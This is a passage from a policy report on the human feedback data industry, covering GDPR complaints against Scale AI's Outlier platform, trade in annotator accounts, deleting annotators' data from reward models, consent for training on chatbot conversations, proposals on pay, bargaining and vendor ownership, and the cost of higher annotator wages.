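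Vendors often share personal details about annotators with their customers. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows it to share an annotator's name, location, education, languages and work history. Developers have good reasons to want some of this information, such as to check that people judging Spanish answers speak the language. For most purposes, though, the vendor could confirm that an annotator is qualified without sharing their name.

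### The complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, each on behalf of one worker (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Two went to Austria's data protection authority and one each to those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. A company with its main European office in one EU country can usually deal with a single lead regulator. According to the complaints, Scale AI has no such office, so the workers complained where they live and work.

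The most detailed allegations are about tracking, and the complaints mention up to 19 trackers. One Dutch worker's record of network connections on 22 May 2026 showed trackers linked to LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and others, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that Fullstory's software, which records how people use a website, logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based group that worked with noyb, found that someone could turn these records into a video of the whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

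Advertising trackers could also be a problem for Scale AI's customers, because Meta, which owns part of Scale AI, competes with several of them. If a Facebook tracker received page details that included project names, Meta could learn something about its rivals' work. The published accounts don't show that this happened.

The complaints also object to biometric checks. Workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to the verification company Persona, and noyb alleges that Outlier repeats these checks without explanation. Finally, noyb alleges that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no answer. If so, the reply to even the latest request was almost two months past the longest legal deadline when noyb filed the complaints. This allegation should be the easiest to decide, because it depends on whether Scale AI can produce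 its replies.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately, and that it does not sell annotators' data or use it to train customers' models.

As Scale AI says, its policy discloses a lot, including selfies, facial measurements, repeated identity checks and sharing data with advertising networks, but disclosing these practices does not make them legal. Tracking software that a website does not strictly need generally requires consent under a separate EU law. For identity checks, the policy relies on a legitimate interest in reducing fraud, which would not normally be enough for face recognition, though Scale AI may ask for explicit consent during the check. The policy also mentions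 an alternative to the face check "under certain circumstances", and it may matter a great deal whether these five workers could have used it.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises a notice about screen monitoring that Outlier published in August 2026. On some projects, a tool captures the worker's screen about once a minute, including other tabs and private notifications. Someone who works 20 hours a week on such a project would produce about 1,200 images a week. Scale AI normally deletes the images after seven days but can keep screen video for 90 days.

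Annotators start the tool themselves, but according to the notice, Scale AI's legal basis for this monitoring is legitimate interest, not consent. People who refuse can't do paid work on those projects, though they can work on others. An automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. The GDPR restricts such decisions when software alone makes them, so Scale AI would need to show that a person is properly involved or that an exception applies.

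noyb has asked the regulators to consider fines and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for DiPLab, told Reuters that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That is one task every seven minutes without sleep. He compared this with incentives at the delivery company Glovo, which Italy's data protection authority fined in 2021.

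No regulator had made a finding against Scale AI over the complaints by 3 November 2026, and none has announced one since. Because there is no lead authority, the four regulators could reach different conclusions about the same software.

### The trade in European accounts

Identity checks are partly meant to stop people from working on someone else's account. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed as people who wanted to buy, sell or share Outlier accounts. One posed as a Spanish resident, and a man with a Kenyan phone number asked him for a phone number and identity document. The man planned to open an account through a residential proxy, a service that makes an internet connection appear to come from an ordinary home. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID.

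Another trader offered an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. He took $100, demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. When the reporters advertised for people to work on a European account in return for 40% of its earnings, six Kenyans replied. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

The investigation can't show how much feedback comes from borrowed accounts, because the reporters never obtained a working account and people who trade in false identities are not reliable witnesses. But both sides have a clear incentive to share accounts. At $35 an hour, the worker's 40% share would be $14, many times what most Kenyan data workers in the 2025 survey earned, and the account's owner would get $21 an hour without doing the work.

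Borrowed accounts can also damage the data. A developer that pays for the preferences of Spanish speakers in Spain may get those of someone in Nairobi who translates the prompts. Confidential material may reach people who never signed an agreement. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires everyone to pass an identity check before working and looks for suspicious behaviour.

A single identity check at sign-up does little to stop a real Spanish resident from renting out the account afterwards. A check at a predictable time has the same weakness, because the owner can log in to take the selfie. A vendor therefore has a reason to check some people unexpectedly while they work. It has less reason to check everyone repeatedly without explanation, or to keep facial measurements for up to two years after a person last used the site.

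A less intrusive system could start with a document check and repeat it only when something changes, such as the person's device, their bank account or the country they connect from. The vendor could compare the person's face with the document, record whether they matched and delete the measurements. Anyone who objected could have a short video call with staff instead. This system would miss some careful fraudsters, so the vendor might still need occasional random checks on confidential projects.

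Most of the other purposes don't require pictures of the whole screen, and advertising trackers serve none of them. Task software can record working time for pay. Questions with known answers can catch people who lack the promised skills, regardless of the identity on their passports. If a client needs proof that nobody copied its material, the vendor could capture only the task window, although that would not reveal a second program copying from it.

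Outlier could also narrow the gap in pay between countries. This would reduce the incentive for fraud, which no identity check can do, but it would cost Outlier or its clients more.

### Access requests from Kenya and Nigeria

The right of access can help workers find out about their own jobs. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) worked with five former content moderators who used the GDPR to request their employment records. Three in Kenya wrote to the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, and two in Nigeria wrote to Sama. Several had never received copies of documents they had signed.

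They first asked each company to confirm that it held their data and then listed what they wanted. If an answer was incomplete, they sent up to three follow-up requests. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

Teleperformance and Sama both initially replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR, but later provided some records. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link and offered payslips through a website that two of the former employees could no longer log in to. Sama sent much more, though one worker's confidentiality agreement arrived without its second page, which contained eight of the 17 clauses. Four of the five workers eventually got a contract or an appointment letter.

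One Teleperformance moderator was officially a "Swahili customer service representative", paid 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month for at least 45 hours a week, or less than $1.20 an hour. Bonuses of up to 20% depended on targets that the contracts did not specify. Sama renewed one contract for just one week, and its confidentiality agreement lasted for five years after the worker left.

Five people are too few to show what is typical, and all five were moderators who had already spoken publicly. But the companies supplied the records, which makes them stronger evidence than memories of what a manager promised. An annotator at an outsourcing firm could use the same method to ask for time logs, quality scores and the reasons for rejected work. It helps to ask early, before the firm deletes the records. Teleperformance told one worker that it deletes performance reviews and attendance records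 12 or 20 months after closing an employee's account.

The legal basis is less certain than the results suggest. For people outside the EU, the GDPR applies mainly when a company handles their data in connection with the activities of an EU office. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that it applies whenever a company moves personal data into or out of the EU, wherever the person lives, but the law does not use that test. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has an office in the Netherlands, so the moderators could argue that the GDPR covered them, but no court or regulator ruled on it. A Kenyan freelancer on Outlier would probably have a much weaker argument if Scale AI has no EU office.

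### Deleting an annotator's data after training

Suppose an annotator in Vienna made 400 of the 40,000 comparisons a developer used to train a reward model. She then closes her account and asks the vendor and the developer to delete everything.

A person's right to have her data deleted depends on the companies' legal ground for using it. If they relied on consent, she can withdraw it, and they have to delete the data unless they have another ground for keeping it. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier training illegal. If they relied on legitimate interest, she can object, and they need compelling reasons to keep using the data. If they relied on a contract, they can keep the data they still need for it.

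| What remains | Can the companies remove it? |
|---|---|
| Selfies, identity documents and facial measurements | Yes, unless they need them for a legal claim |
| Pay and tax records | Only when the legal retention period ends |
| Her comparisons and written reasons | Yes, or they can remove everything that identifies her |
| Copies that others downloaded from a public dataset | Only if whoever has them cooperates |
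| Her effect on the reward model | Only by retraining it without her comparisons |
| Her effect on a chatbot trained with that reward model | Only by retraining the chatbot too |

The effect on the reward model is hard to remove because training does not store each comparison in a separate place. In simplified form, one comparison changes the model like this:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(1-p)\,\nabla_{\theta}\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

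Here θ is all the numbers inside the model, η is a small step size, and p is the probability the model gave to the answer she chose. The last part is the direction of change that most quickly widens the gap between the two scores. For the football question, p was 0.82, so the step has a weight of 0.18.

The next comparison starts from the changed model, so its p and direction differ slightly from what they would have been without her. After thousands of steps, the developer can't simply subtract her 400 comparisons. Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, are meant to cancel their effect, but it is difficult to prove that the effect is completely gone.

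Retraining the reward model without her data fully removes its influence from that model and takes much less computation than building a new language model. The developer would then have to repeat the chatbot's preference-based training with the new reward model. Since her comparisons were 1% of the data, users would probably notice no difference. A developer could prepare for deletion requests by training ten reward models, each on a different group of annotators, and averaging the models' scores. Each request would then affect only one model, but each model would learn from a tenth of the data and probably be less accurate.

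Whether the law requires retraining depends on whether the trained model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model is anonymous only if anyone is very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it. An ordinary reward model returns only a score, so recovering one annotator's opinions from it would be difficult. The case for retraining is stronger if the model writes out its reasons, because it might repeat personal details from the annotator's written explanations. A model that takes her worker number as an input and predicts her choices would also be a profile of her, and the developer should at least delete the part specific to her.

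Scale AI promises in its policy to prevent further use of data that it can't delete "for technical reasons". That is sensible for an old backup. If the promise also applied to reward models, a customer might have to withdraw one because a single annotator had left, though Scale AI would probably reject that reading.

noyb takes a strict view of technical excuses. In a 2024 dispute about false information in ChatGPT's answers, Fortune (2024) quotes its lawyer Maartje de Graaf as saying that technology has to follow the law, "not the other way around". That is a good argument when a chatbot spreads false claims about someone. It is less convincing for a reward model from which nobody can learn anything about the annotator. A reasonable rule would be to delete her comparisons immediately, tell everyone who received them, and leave them out of all future training. Because preference data goes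 out of date quickly, her influence on the developer's newest models would probably fade anyway.

### Consent for users' conversations and ratings

Developers have mostly trained on chatbot users' data unless people opted out. In 2024 Meta planned to train its AI on European users' posts and images. It claimed a legitimate interest instead of asking permission, as The Decoder's *Meta's 'legitimate interest' use of personal data for AI challenged* reports. noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and Meta paused the plan for the rest of the year, according to noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Nine more complaints followed over similar plans at X.

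Meta went ahead with training AI on adults' public posts and people's conversations with its chatbot in May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it. It offered a form for objecting. OpenAI also trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations by default and let users turn this off in the settings. Google used Gemini conversations to improve its services unless people switched off their activity history. Its human reviewers saw some of these conversations, which Google could keep for up to three years even if the user deleted them.

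In autumn 2025, Anthropic required existing Claude users to choose whether it could train on their chats, but the switch was already set to yes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. In Europe, a developer that presets the switch to yes would therefore need another legal ground, most likely legitimate interest.

Under the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could let the company train on the related conversation even if the user had opted out of training. Many users probably think they are sending only the rating. The conversation may contain very private information, such as details of a symptom or a divorce. It may also describe someone else, such as a friend with depression, who has not agreed to share that information.

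Developers could fix much of this by offering two buttons, one that sends only the rating and one that also sends the conversation. The second would come with a short explanation that staff may read the conversation and use it to train future models. Developers would get fewer conversations this way, and a thumbs-down is of little use for training without the text it refers to, so they have a strong reason to keep collecting both together.

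## What policies are proposed for the market in feedback data?

Some proposals deal with the trade in feedback data, including what buyers must disclose, who may own a vendor and how annotators could get a better price. They address problems outside the reach of privacy law, which can make a vendor delete an annotator's selfie but can't help a vendor that depends on one customer for half its income. Most of the proposals come from annotators' groups and think tanks, and few are law.

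### A few large buyers

The leading AI laboratories each spend about $1 billion a year on annotated data, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. One publicly traded American vendor earned about 58% of its 2025 revenue from a single customer, more than the 48% that Silva found, and its customers can generally leave with 30 to 90 days' notice. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) describes outsourcing firms in the same position, which have to deliver a lot of work quickly or risk losing the contract.

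Buyers also have many suppliers to choose from. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) found data work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and identified 17 major firms, which mostly serve North American and European clients.

Low pay can result from an oversupply of workers as well as from buyer power. In *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, Arets interviewed Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan annotator who joined Scale AI's platform Remotasks in 2020. He earned $10 to $20 an hour at first. His pay fell as more people joined, and he once worked three hours for $2. A platform that admits anyone with a laptop can cut its rates even if it has many customers. Specialists are much better placed because the same few developers compete for a limited number of lawyers and doctors.

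Secrecy makes the problem worse. Non-disclosure agreements often stop annotators from comparing pay and conditions, and developers rarely name their vendors. A developer willing to pay extra for decent conditions can't easily tell which vendors provide them, so a good vendor has trouble charging more than a bad one.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, valuing the company at $29 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta but kept his seat on Scale AI's board. Meta's rivals now had a supplier that was nearly half owned by a competitor and had one of that competitor's employees on its board.

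Google, Scale AI's largest customer, was talking to other vendors soon after the Meta deal, and Microsoft and xAI reportedly wanted to pull back too. OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale AI, but within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out the work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), OpenAI had started phasing it out before the deal because it needed more specialised data, and Scale AI had supplied only a small fraction of its needs.

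The episode suggests that large customers can protect themselves by leaving a vendor that loses its neutrality. Annotators who lose work when those customers leave have no such protection.

### What a vendor learns about its customers

Vendors often help developers design their data during training, which shows the vendors which abilities a developer is trying to improve. An order for thousands of comparisons about Korean tax law, for example, is a strong hint about the developer's next product. Hovde sees three dangers if a vendor falls under the influence of a rival country. The vendor could pass on trade secrets or valuable datasets. It could also poison the data by adding false examples that make a model misbehave. And if rival countries' vendors dominated the market, the United States would no longer be able to see an important part of AI development.

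These risks are plausible, but Hovde gives no example of a vendor that has stolen secrets or poisoned a model for a foreign government. Developers also have some defence against poisoning because they already test whether a supplier's data improves a model, though a subtle attack might pass if it only affected answers on a rare topic.

### What annotators' organisations demand

Kenya's Data Labelers Association launched in February 2025 and gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*. A few months later it had 800 members, most of whom kept their membership secret because they feared the platforms. The founders had wanted a trade union, but found it difficult to set one up in Kenya.

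The association is drafting a code of conduct for employers with the labour ministry and others. AFP (2025) reports that the code would include an employment contract with "equitable pay", freedom of association, breaks, and psychological support for people exposed to harmful content. Kanyugi adds sick leave and maternity leave to the list. He says the outsourcing firm CloudFactory is already willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. When he worked there, he earned about $180 a month and spent $80 of it on getting to work.

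In *Human Capital*, the association's president, Kinyua (2026), says she wants to know whom she is working for and what the technology will do. She also wants normal hours, holidays, medical cover and an end to arbitrary account closures. Kinyua thinks publicly naming companies has worked better than the law so far. She describes Kenya's bill on outsourcing firms as already passed, confusing it, as often happens, with the other bill of the same name. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the association also campaigns against harsh non-disclosure agreements.

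At a meeting in Nairobi, data workers from Kenya and Germany agreed on eight demands, published in SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*. They want employee status, contracts signed directly with the client, extra pay for nights and weekends, and uniform worldwide standards for benefits and conditions. For workers who see disturbing content, they want access to independent clinicians at any hour and after the job ends, and regular assessments of how much each person can tolerate.

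Direct contracts would make it clear who is responsible for annotators. But developers often need a team for only six weeks, and few would want to employ thousands of people for such a short time. The assessments could also backfire if companies used them to reject applicants instead of limiting the material those applicants see.

The newest group is Data Workers United, which held its first event online in late November 2026 with more than a hundred people. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya and the United States run it with the DAIR research institute and SUPERRR Lab. A philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, funds the group. It plans to spend two years building a network, offering training and supporting labour disputes, and to hold a global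 congress in autumn 2027. Participants at the launch asked for recognition and for help with organising, but the group has not yet presented a list of policies.

### Eight proposals and their legal status

Most of the eight main proposals have precedents in other industries' laws. Kenya's outsourcing bill comes closest to being written for the feedback data industry, but it deals with liability and contains none of the eight proposals.

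| Proposal | Nearest existing model | Status for annotation, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain reporting | Modern slavery statements in Britain and Australia | Law in general terms, with no duty to report annotators' pay |
| Audits and certificates | EU rules for importers of certain minerals | On paper |
| Conditions in public contracts | Minimum pay on US federal service contracts | On paper for work done abroad |
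| Pay floors for the self-employed | New York City's rates for app-based drivers | On paper |
| Bargaining by the self-employed | EU competition guidelines from 2022 | Permitted in the EU; a US bill would let more contractors bargain |
| Security and ownership rules | US screening of foreign investment | Law for some investments; a wider duty to notify is on paper |
| Public or open collections | France's compar:IA | In use, and needs no new law |
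| Cooperatives and royalties | Music royalties | Permitted, but annotators have no general right to royalties |

### Supply-chain reporting

Brookings wants countries to require transparency about data workers' tasks and benefits. A useful law would make each large developer publish its vendors' names, the countries where annotators work, and the annotators' median and lowest hourly pay, counting time spent waiting and training.

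Britain's Modern Slavery Act shows how a disclosure law can fail. Companies with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement on what they do about slavery in their supply chains, but a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. Australia has a similar law that covers Appen. Neither law requires figures on pay, and an annotator can be badly underpaid without working in conditions close to slavery.

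In *Securing US AI Supply Chains*, a paper for an American foreign policy network, Sajjad (2025) proposes that American technology companies disclose how much they invest in training centres and digital infrastructure in countries such as Kenya and India. These disclosures could help governments that want more than low-paid jobs, but they would not show what annotators earn, and a company that invests heavily in a training centre could still pay the people in it $1.15 an hour.

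Developers reasonably object to publishing everything, because a list of vendors and prices could reveal their plans to competitors. A law could reduce this problem by letting developers delay publication by six months and requiring them to report pay by country instead of by project. Clothing companies have published lists of their factories for years. Reporting wouldn't raise anyone's pay by itself, but it would let annotators, journalists and regulators check claims they now have to take on trust.

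### Audits and certificates

Sajjad also proposes yearly independent audits for companies that have revenue above $1 billion or receive federal money. Auditors would combine existing standards for managing AI risks with the ILO's labour standards, and make unannounced visits in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Mercor would probably pass the revenue threshold in 2026.

Sajjad's main precedent is cobalt mining. In 2016 Amnesty International reported on child labour in Congolese mines that supplied major electronics companies, and the industry then introduced audits. Sajjad writes that audited sites now have less of the worst child labour and better safety, although child labour continues. She credits an American disclosure law with part of the pressure, but that law covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold but not cobalt, so public embarrassment probably mattered more.

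Annotation is harder to inspect than mining because many annotators work at home. A vendor can also prepare its office for an inspection, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company while workers complained about its pay and conditions.

Vendors keep detailed records, which makes remote audits easier. An auditor could pick 50 annotators at random, compare their logged hours with their pay and interview them confidentially. If a tenth of the workforce earned less than the vendor claimed, the chance of the sample including none of them would be about 0.5% (0.9^50). The regulator could choose the auditor and charge the vendor, so that the auditor would not depend on the vendor for future work.

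Sajjad proposes making American export licences depend on certificates of fair labour. Companies would have to show that they pay living wages, protect workers' mental health and do not use agreements that silence workers. The proposal is modelled on the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which presumes that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Customs officers can enforce that law by holding shipments at the border, but a file of preference comparisons does not pass through customs. A developer that exports nothing under licence would also not need the certificate.

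A simpler proposal in the same paper is for the Federal Trade Commission to use existing consumer law and treat opaque and exploitative annotation chains as an unfair or deceptive practice. This could work well against a developer that advertises fair pay and doesn't provide it, but it would be hard to apply to one that has never mentioned its annotators, since it has not misled anyone about them.

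### Conditions in public contracts

Governments can also attach conditions to their own spending. Sajjad suggests that companies receiving federal contracts, research grants or access to government supercomputers should have to pass the audits. American law already sets minimum pay for many workers on federal service contracts, but only for work done in the United States.

Public contracts are a small part of most developers' income, so a developer might decide to do without them. But the condition could benefit annotators well beyond those contracts, because a developer usually sells much the same model to everyone. Training a separate one for the government would cost far more than paying annotators properly.

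The political prospects are poor in the United States. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on responsible AI, and federal policy has favoured speed since then. A European government or a large city could try the idea first, starting with annotation done after the contract begins, because a company cannot change how it treated people before then.

### Pay floors across the industry

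The WageIndicator Foundation has proposed a "Living Tariff", a regional minimum rate for the self-employed, based on the cost of living. Arets presented it at an ILO conference.

The rate has to allow for unpaid time. New York City's rules for ride-hailing drivers do this by dividing by the share of time that drivers spend with passengers. The same method for annotators would look like this:

$$\text{rate per hour of tasks} = \frac{\text{hourly living costs} + \text{hourly expenses}}{\text{share of working time spent on tasks}}$$

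Suppose an annotator needs $15 an hour to live on and spends $1 an hour on internet and equipment. She spends 29 hours a week on tasks and eight waiting for them, so tasks take up 78.4% of her time. Her minimum pay is then $16 / 0.784, or about $20.40 per hour of tasks. If the platform cut her waiting to three hours, the minimum would fall to about $17.70. Platforms would therefore save money by reducing waiting time.

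They could also do so by letting fewer people work. In 2024 Uber and Lyft locked many New York drivers out of their apps during quiet periods, partly because of this formula. But Kanyugi's experience shows what can happen when a platform keeps adding workers without any floor.

A regional rate would not satisfy all annotators' groups. Under a Living Tariff, someone in Nairobi could still earn far less than someone in Berlin for identical work, which the Kenyan and German workers call digital colonialism. A single worldwide rate would remove the difference, but it would also remove the main reason many developers hire in Nairobi, so a regional floor seems the safer place to start.

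A buyer can set a minimum wage for workers at all its suppliers, wherever they are, so that vendors gain nothing by moving. One company told AFP that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers. If it applied that rule in Kenya, the minimum would be about fourteen times what some annotators there earn.

### Collective bargaining

AWU-CWA and TechEquity want annotators to be able to organise and bargain without fear of breaking non-disclosure agreements. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* makes a broader case for bargaining as employers introduce AI. Bargaining can cover problems that a legislator might overlook. In *Organizing Across Borders*, Kinyua describes how data workers in Essen, Germany, won special glasses and breaks from the screen to reduce eye strain. Their example inspired the Kenyan association.

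Competition law can also make it harder for self-employed annotators to bargain collectively, because it may treat them as separate businesses. If a thousand freelancers agree not to accept less than $5 per comparison, it can look like illegal price-fixing. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that allow self-employed people without staff to bargain collectively with the platforms they work through, including for online work, without breaching competition law. The guidelines don't require platforms to negotiate.

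American rules on collective bargaining by contractors are stricter. Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers a right to bargain in 2024, and California followed in 2025, but neither law covers annotators. The PRO Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in March 2025, would treat more contractors as employees for union rights, but not annotators who really run independent businesses.

Annotators have limited power even when they have legal rights. Brookings reports that moderators in Turkey said a TikTok contractor dismissed them for trying to form a union. A strike in one country achieves little if the work can continue in another.

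Cross-border groups such as Data Workers United could make that harder. But ordinary annotators might gain the most bargaining power by negotiating with the developer as well as the vendor, since the developer sets the price.

### Security and ownership rules

Hovde wants the United States to use two powers it already has. The first is review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that can block foreign investments on security grounds. Foreign investors would have to notify CFIUS before investing in an American annotation vendor. Requiring notice in every case would need a rule change, but Hovde thinks guidance could already cover vendors whose data trains models for national security or critical infrastructure.

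The Commerce Department can also block technology from companies under the influence of foreign adversaries, as it did with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024. Hovde would use this power to stop American developers from relying on such vendors for sensitive work, but would still let them buy freely from most foreign companies. If Indian vendors grow, for instance, she would rather the United States be a more important customer to them than China.

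None of this would have affected Meta's investment in Scale AI, because both companies are American. Protecting developers from a domestic rival would require a different rule, such as one that makes vendors disclose their large shareholders and hide each customer's projects from them. Large developers seem able to protect themselves, but a small developer with only one suitable vendor might need such a rule.

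The proposals would also do little about Mercor's plan to win customers in China, because CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American companies, not their sales abroad. Export controls could apply if a dataset contained restricted technical knowledge, but vendors could still sell most ordinary comparisons. Hovde suggests that the Commerce Department study whether vendors' software needs new controls.

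Stricter security could easily make life worse for annotators, since vendors might respond with more screen recording and broader non-disclosure agreements. It also wouldn't stop someone with a borrowed account from copying confidential prompts, whoever owned the vendor. A sensible rule would let vendors keep prompts, project details and annotation instructions confidential where necessary, but not let them forbid annotators from discussing pay, hours or health.

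### Public and open collections

A government can also pay to collect feedback and publish it. France's culture ministry runs compar:IA, a website where anyone can ask two unnamed chatbots a question and choose the better answer. The ministry publishes the conversations and votes, which gives researchers preference comparisons in French that they would otherwise have to buy. An earlier volunteer project, OpenAssistant, released more than 160,000 messages in 35 languages in 2023.

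Public collections make the most sense where companies have little reason to pay for data, such as in smaller languages. They would also help universities and small developers compete with laboratories that keep their human data secret. By the earlier estimate, a carefully made dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference would cost at most about $3 million, which most governments could afford.

A public set of comparisons would go out of date quickly, but old comparisons can still be very useful, as Skywork's reward models showed. A government could also add a few thousand new comparisons every few months instead of paying for one large set.

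Free data raises two fairness problems. The richest developers can use it too, so taxpayers may subsidise them. And a website that relies on volunteers doesn't pay them, which is fine when people answer a few questions out of curiosity but a poor way to get hundreds of hours of work. A public project that hired annotators could pay them properly and publish its rates so that other buyers could compare theirs.

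### Cooperatives and royalties

In a cooperative, annotators would own the vendor and share its profit. Mercor's gross margin is 33%, so there would probably be money to share, although some of that margin has to pay for offices, software and finding customers.

Karya in India is the nearest example in practice to a cooperative, though it is not one. Brookings recommends it for its promise of fair wages to people in rural areas. Karya has also promised workers a share of the money when it resells their data.

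Royalties may not earn annotators much for preference comparisons. Suppose an annotator makes 400 of the 40,000 comparisons in a dataset and earns $1,600. The vendor later sells the dataset again for $240,000 and gives 20% to the annotators. Her 1% share of that $48,000 is $480, on top of her original pay. But customers usually own what they order, and a developer that wants an advantage over its rivals won't let the vendor sell the same data to them, which would leave her with no royalty.

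Royalties suit recordings of a rare language better than comparisons of chatbot answers, because many buyers may want the same recordings for years. A royalty on the finished chatbot's revenue would not depend on the data being resold, but nobody can say precisely how much of that revenue came from one annotator's 400 comparisons. For most annotators, a higher rate when they do the work would be simpler and less risky than a royalty.

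Cooperatives are more promising for experts, who need little equipment and can bring a reputation with them. A cooperative of 200 doctors could sell medical rubrics directly to developers. It would have more trouble filling an order that needs 5,000 people within days, and large platforms are most useful for orders like that.

### China's support for annotation companies

China is trying to build up its annotation industry. Hovde writes that the government often helps vendors with low-interest loans and cheap offices, and that Chinese developers sometimes have to use data processed in mainland China. The national policy of December 2024 sets a target of more than 20% annual growth for the industry until 2027, and the authorities have chosen seven cities as annotation centres.

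Foreign vendors benefit from Chinese demand too. Revenue from the Chinese business of Appen, an Australian company, grew by 75% in 2025 to $102.9 million, about 45% of the group's total. Chinese developers would have needed more data even without the subsidies, so this growth doesn't show that the subsidies work.

Sajjad argues that Chinese companies offer annotators steadier work than American platforms and could lure them away. Cheap offices may well encourage vendors to employ people in teams, and a fixed salary is easier to live on than a few cents per task. But her paper gives no figures for how many annotators have switched, and Huxiu's account of an order passing through layers of subcontractors shows that annotation work in China can be just as precarious.

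Unlike most of the other proposals, subsidies give vendors a reason to stay. A government could therefore protect annotators by lending only to vendors that pay a living wage and limit exposure to harmful material. Kenya, for example, could offer cheap offices on the same conditions.

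## What would stricter rules cost preference-based training, and what would they improve?

Stricter rules would make human feedback data more expensive, and developers need a lot of it. Higher wages would cost large developers little compared with what they spend on computing. Limits on workers' exposure to disturbing content, privacy rules and uniform quality standards are harder to reconcile with training, because they affect which data a developer can collect.

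### What higher wages would cost

If a developer needs 100,000 preference comparisons and an annotator spends five minutes on each, the work takes 8,333 hours. Long answers take more time to compare, and careful projects have several people judge each pair, so the table also shows the wages if three people each spend 20 minutes on each pair.

| Hourly pay | One person, 5 minutes | Three people, 20 minutes each |
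|---|---|---|
| $2 | About $17,000 | $200,000 |
| $15 | $125,000 | $1.5 million |
| $60 | $500,000 | $6 million |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, about $75,000 a minute, $500,000 in wages equals less than seven minutes of spending, and $6 million equals about 80 minutes. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

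These totals include the cost of serving customers, so training alone is a fairer comparison. The most expensive single training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The $6 million would add at most 3% to a run costing $200 million or more. Developers also spend far more on research than on the final run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to final runs for released models.

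Smaller developers would notice the difference. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in about a year, and its competitor Z.ai spent $216 million. Wages of $6 million would be about 4% of what MiniMax spent, or 6% including a vendor's fee.

A leading developer also buys much more than one dataset. If it spends $1 billion a year on annotated data, as Hovde reports, and two-thirds of that reaches annotators, a 50% raise for all of them would cost about $330 million. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's computing bill at its current rate. A minimum wage would cost less, because much of the money already goes to specialists who earn far more than any likely minimum.

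Universities and makers of public datasets would have the most trouble paying higher wages. A research group with $50,000 for wages can buy 300,000 five-minute comparisons at $2 an hour, 40,000 at $15, or 10,000 at $60. Unless grants grew with wages, researchers would have to work with less data.

### How much fewer errors are worth

Higher pay could partly cover its own cost if it reduced labeling errors, because developers would then need fewer labels. Suppose 60% of careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B. If 20% of labels flip at random, 56% of the labels will favor A (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). If 30% flip, 54% will favor A.

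The smaller the lead, the more labels it takes to detect. To be reasonably confident that A is ahead of an even split, by the usual standard of two standard errors, a developer would need 100 labels without errors, about 278 with 20% errors and 625 with 30%. In general, random flips shrink the lead by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, and the number of labels needed grows with the square of that shrinkage:

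$$\text{labels needed} \propto \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

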